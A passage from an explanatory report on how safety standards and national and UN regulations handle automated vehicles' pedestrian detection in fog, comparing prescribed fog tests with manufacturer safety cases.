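Under ISO 21448, engineers identify the hazard, decide how much risk is acceptable, look for conditions that could trigger the hazard, and judge whether the car's response is good enough. If it isn't, they can improve the detector, exclude fog from the ODD or have the car hand over to a driver. They then test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the cars after release.

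The standard lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft that preceded it, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), allows the criterion for acceptable risk to be a number or a qualitative judgement. One of its examples is a limit of one accident per "X km", derived from traffic statistics, but it gives no value for X. An annex works through an acceptable rate of false alarms, rather than misses, for automatic emergency braking.

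The search for triggering conditions is the weakest step. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (2022), Xing, Jia and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive and systematic method for it existed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the standard's list of factors is not exhaustive. A developer could therefore list fog but overlook fog lit by an oncoming car's headlights. In the CEREMA chamber, fog lit this way hid everything close to the car.

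ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. It builds on a British document, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which groups fog with dust and smoke as particles in the air. The vocabulary can include numbers, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, but these describe the weather and don't specify what a car must cope with. In the example, the ODD description shows whether the car should have been driving. If its limit was a visibility of 200 metres, the car also failed to detect that the fog was too thick, and engineers have two perception faults to explain. If the description said only "light fog", nobody could determine whether the car was outside its limits.

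ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it set safety requirements for the network and its data, analyse the network's errors, and argue that it is safe enough for its task. They would have to check whether the training and test images included enough pedestrians in fog of a given density, and whether annotators had labelled the barely visible ones. The document does not set a required number of foggy images or a minimum recall.

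*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that developers need to use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the AI standards together. Its case studies show how flaws in AI perception can cause dangerous behaviour even in components that an ISO 26262 analysis rated as needing only ordinary quality management.

The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it excludes systems like Tesla's FSD. The developer works through long lists of topics, explains why any do not apply, and has an independent assessor check the result. The developer must also track indicators that would show if part of the argument were wrong. For example, if a safety case claimed that the detector finds 99% of pedestrians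 40 metres away at a visibility of 100 metres, but road data showed that it finds only 95%, the developer would have to revise the case.

None of the five standards sets a minimum visibility, a detection distance or a maximum miss rate in fog. A developer could follow all of them and still release the detector in the example if it argued convincingly that such misses would be rare enough.

### The United Nations rules

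Many countries, including the UK, Japan and the EU member states, use vehicle regulations drawn up by a United Nations forum and recognise one another's approvals. A national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, usually with the help of a testing organisation.

Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. The car must be able to detect road users at least 46 metres ahead if it can drive at up to 60 km/h, and at least 150 metres ahead if it can drive at up to 130 km/h. The 150-metre requirement is close to the 148 metres a car needs to stop from 130 km/h if it responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the wet-road value used earlier.

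The car may fall short of these distances in fog, but it must detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate, for example by slowing down, preventing activation or handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer describes how the car does this and the authority assesses the description, but the regulation specifies no test in fog. The regulation gives bad weather as an example of an unplanned event that requires a handover. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as slowing to a stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time, and it has to drive that distance safely in the conditions that prompted the handover.

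The newer Regulation 185 covers automated driving in general. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel text for countries that use a different UN agreement, such as the United States and China. It was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) recorded receiving the draft from the responsible committee on 28 July, and governments then had six months to object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

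Manufacturers will have to declare their weather limits, because the description of the ODD must include weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft of the parallel text. The performance requirements are qualitative. For example, the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance". Under a literal reading, the missed pedestrian breaks this rule, but no detector finds everyone, so the authority has to judge whether the safety case shows that such misses are rare enough. Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*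 (2026).

The authority can still run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors run these tests virtually or physically, whether inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. Assessors could therefore check what a car does when fog thickens beyond its declared limit, but would not have to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* shows that negotiators were still working on the wording about driving outside the ODD in summer 2026.

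A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 171, covers driver assistance systems. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes these systems as supporting the driver without replacing them, and allows for the possibility that they will not recognise some environmental conditions. If such a system missed the pedestrian in fog, the driver would still be responsible for braking.

### Approval in different countries

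In the EU, the UN regulations apply alongside a regulation on fully automated vehicles that the European Commission adopted in 2022. The 2022 regulation requires tests and documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. An annotated draft from the European Commission (2021) mentions a minimum range of vision in fog among the operating limits, but the adopted regulation lets the manufacturer set the figure. The regulation also limited each vehicle type to 1,500 new registrations a year. A 2026 amendment by the European Commission begins to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, which seldom drive fast in fog.

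In France, an automated driving system must ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use end, or when it predicts that they will end before it completes a manoeuvre, according to DGITM (2022), the transport ministry's infrastructure directorate. On a foggy motorway, a system that makes this request only once the car is deep in a fog bank could break the rule, even if it detects the fog at that point.

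The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but does not plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027. The government will authorise each self-driving feature for specified locations and circumstances, judge it against a careful and competent human driver, and keep monitoring it in use. It has not yet settled most of the detailed requirements, including any tests in bad weather.

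The United States does not require federal approval before cars are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, none of which specifically covers automated driving, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards, as in the Tesla case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asks for comments on the UN text and explains that each country decides whether to put it into national law. A country that does not must tell the forum why. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and a list of possible chapters published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes safety cases and the capabilities of automated driving systems.

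California requires companies to get a permit before they offer driverless vehicles to the public. Since 2018, applicants have had to identify the conditions in which their vehicles cannot drive reliably, and the rules name fog, snow and wet roads as examples. The company must also certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its ODD. The state's vehicle department reviews the application but does not test the vehicle in fog.

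China's industry ministry, which approves vehicles before sale, has required automated cars since 2021 to recognise when their declared operating conditions no longer hold and to respond safely. In December 2025, it approved two models for driving without constant supervision on set roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. China's representative at the UN said that the country's national rule would follow the UN draft but include more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

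| Rules | Who checks, and when | Must weather limits be declared? | Is behaviour at those limits tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | national authority, before sale | yes | assessed from documents, no set fog test |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | national authority, before sale, then monitoring | yes | at the assessor's choice |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | national authority, before sale | yes | no set visibility |
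| United Kingdom, from 2027 | government, before use, then monitoring | yes | not yet settled |
| United States, federal | NHTSA, after sale | no | no |
| California | vehicle department, before deployment | yes, fog included | no state test |
| China | industry ministry, before sale | yes | the car must recognise the limits; details pending |

In California, a company that had listed fog among its excluded conditions would have to explain why the car that failed to detect the pedestrian was driving in it. Federal law would not have required the company to declare such a limit, so regulators would probably first learn of the problem from a crash report.

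### Emergency braking tests in clear air

Official tests of automatic emergency braking have fixed speeds, targets and pass marks, but they take place in good weather. UN Regulation 152, which applies to cars in Europe and elsewhere, specifies a dry road, daylight and enough visibility to see the target throughout the test. It also advises against testing while driving towards a low sun. The US standard, which NHTSA issued in 2024 and most manufacturers must meet by September 2029, adds pedestrian tests in darkness but rules out testing in rain or snow, or when fog or smoke affects visibility.

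Consumer ratings have followed a similar approach. Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars, has required dry conditions and visibility above 1 kilometre for its standard braking tests, which excludes fog. Its newer procedures vary some scenarios to check a system's robustness, but no major rating programme appears to publish a score for fog of measured density.

Testers have good reason to exclude bad weather, because two laboratories must get the same result for the same car. But this means a car can earn full marks even if its detector fails in light fog. In 2021, the American motoring club AAA sprayed water onto the windscreens of several cars to imitate heavy rain and drove them towards a stationary target car. At 56 km/h, a third of the runs ended in a collision. AAA did not test fog, and water on the windscreen is only one of the ways rain affects a camera.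 But the experiment shows how much fair-weather tests might miss, and that a repeatable test in simulated bad weather is feasible.

### Prescribed fog tests or safety cases

Supporters of a prescribed fog test can argue that it would give buyers and regulators comparable results. An authority could place a dummy in a dark coat 46 metres from a car in a test hall, add fog until visibility is 100 metres, and record whether the car detects the dummy. The fog would leave 25% of the dummy's contrast. The CARISSMA hall has already hosted recordings at up to 50 metres, so a test at this distance is practical. NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' detection distances in fog almost two years after opening its investigation. With a prescribed test, the agency could have had at least one such measurement before the cars went on sale.

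The 150 metres that Regulation 157 specifies for 130 km/h would not fit into that hall, though, and outdoor fog varies too much to set a pass mark. Manufacturers could also tune their software to the official dummy and fog, much as detectors trained on rendered fog learned to cope with the rendering. Testers could make this harder by varying the dummy's coat, the distance and the fog without announcing the details, but they would still need many runs.

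Fixed tests also become outdated. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) criticizes many US vehicle standards for containing detailed test conditions and hardware designs suited to the technology of the 1970s and 1980s. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, AAMVA (2026), supports the UN text's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. This argument applies more to prescribed hardware than to prescribed tests. A rule that a car must detect a pedestrian 46 metres away in a given fog would apply equally to a camera, a radar or a sensor not yet invented.

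Safety cases can cover much more than any set of tests, and each developer can provide the evidence that fits its own vehicle. A robotaxi that never drives in fog needs different evidence from a lorry that crosses foggy valleys every night. A regulator would learn little about the robotaxi from a detection test in fog, because the robotaxi mainly has to recognise fog early and stop somewhere safe. A safety case has to include the conditions the vehicle is likely to encounter, its response when it leaves the ODD and the monitoring after release.

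The main objection to safety cases is that the company with the most to gain from approval writes them. It chooses which evidence to present, and could report an mAP for all road users that hides poor recall for pedestrians. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outside researchers cannot check it, and an authority may have too few specialists to question it properly. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and so treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

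UL 4600 requires independent assessment, which reduces this danger if the assessor has the skill and freedom to reject the argument. But without a numerical limit, an assessor can only judge whether the reasoning is sound, and two competent assessors may disagree about how many missed pedestrians are reasonable. General wording can also fail to cover local weather. Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canadian officials asked during their consultation whether conditions such as winter highways raised risks that the draft had missed. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new rules a beginning rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

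The case for combining the two approaches is stronger than the case for either alone. A safety case could cover the whole vehicle, and a few public tests could check the claims it most depends on. If a car is approved for visibility down to 100 metres, an authority could test whether it detects a pedestrian at its required stopping distance in that fog, and whether it slows down or leaves the road when visibility drops to 80 metres. Regulation 185 allows both tests, but an authority will need access to a suitable hall to run them in real fog.
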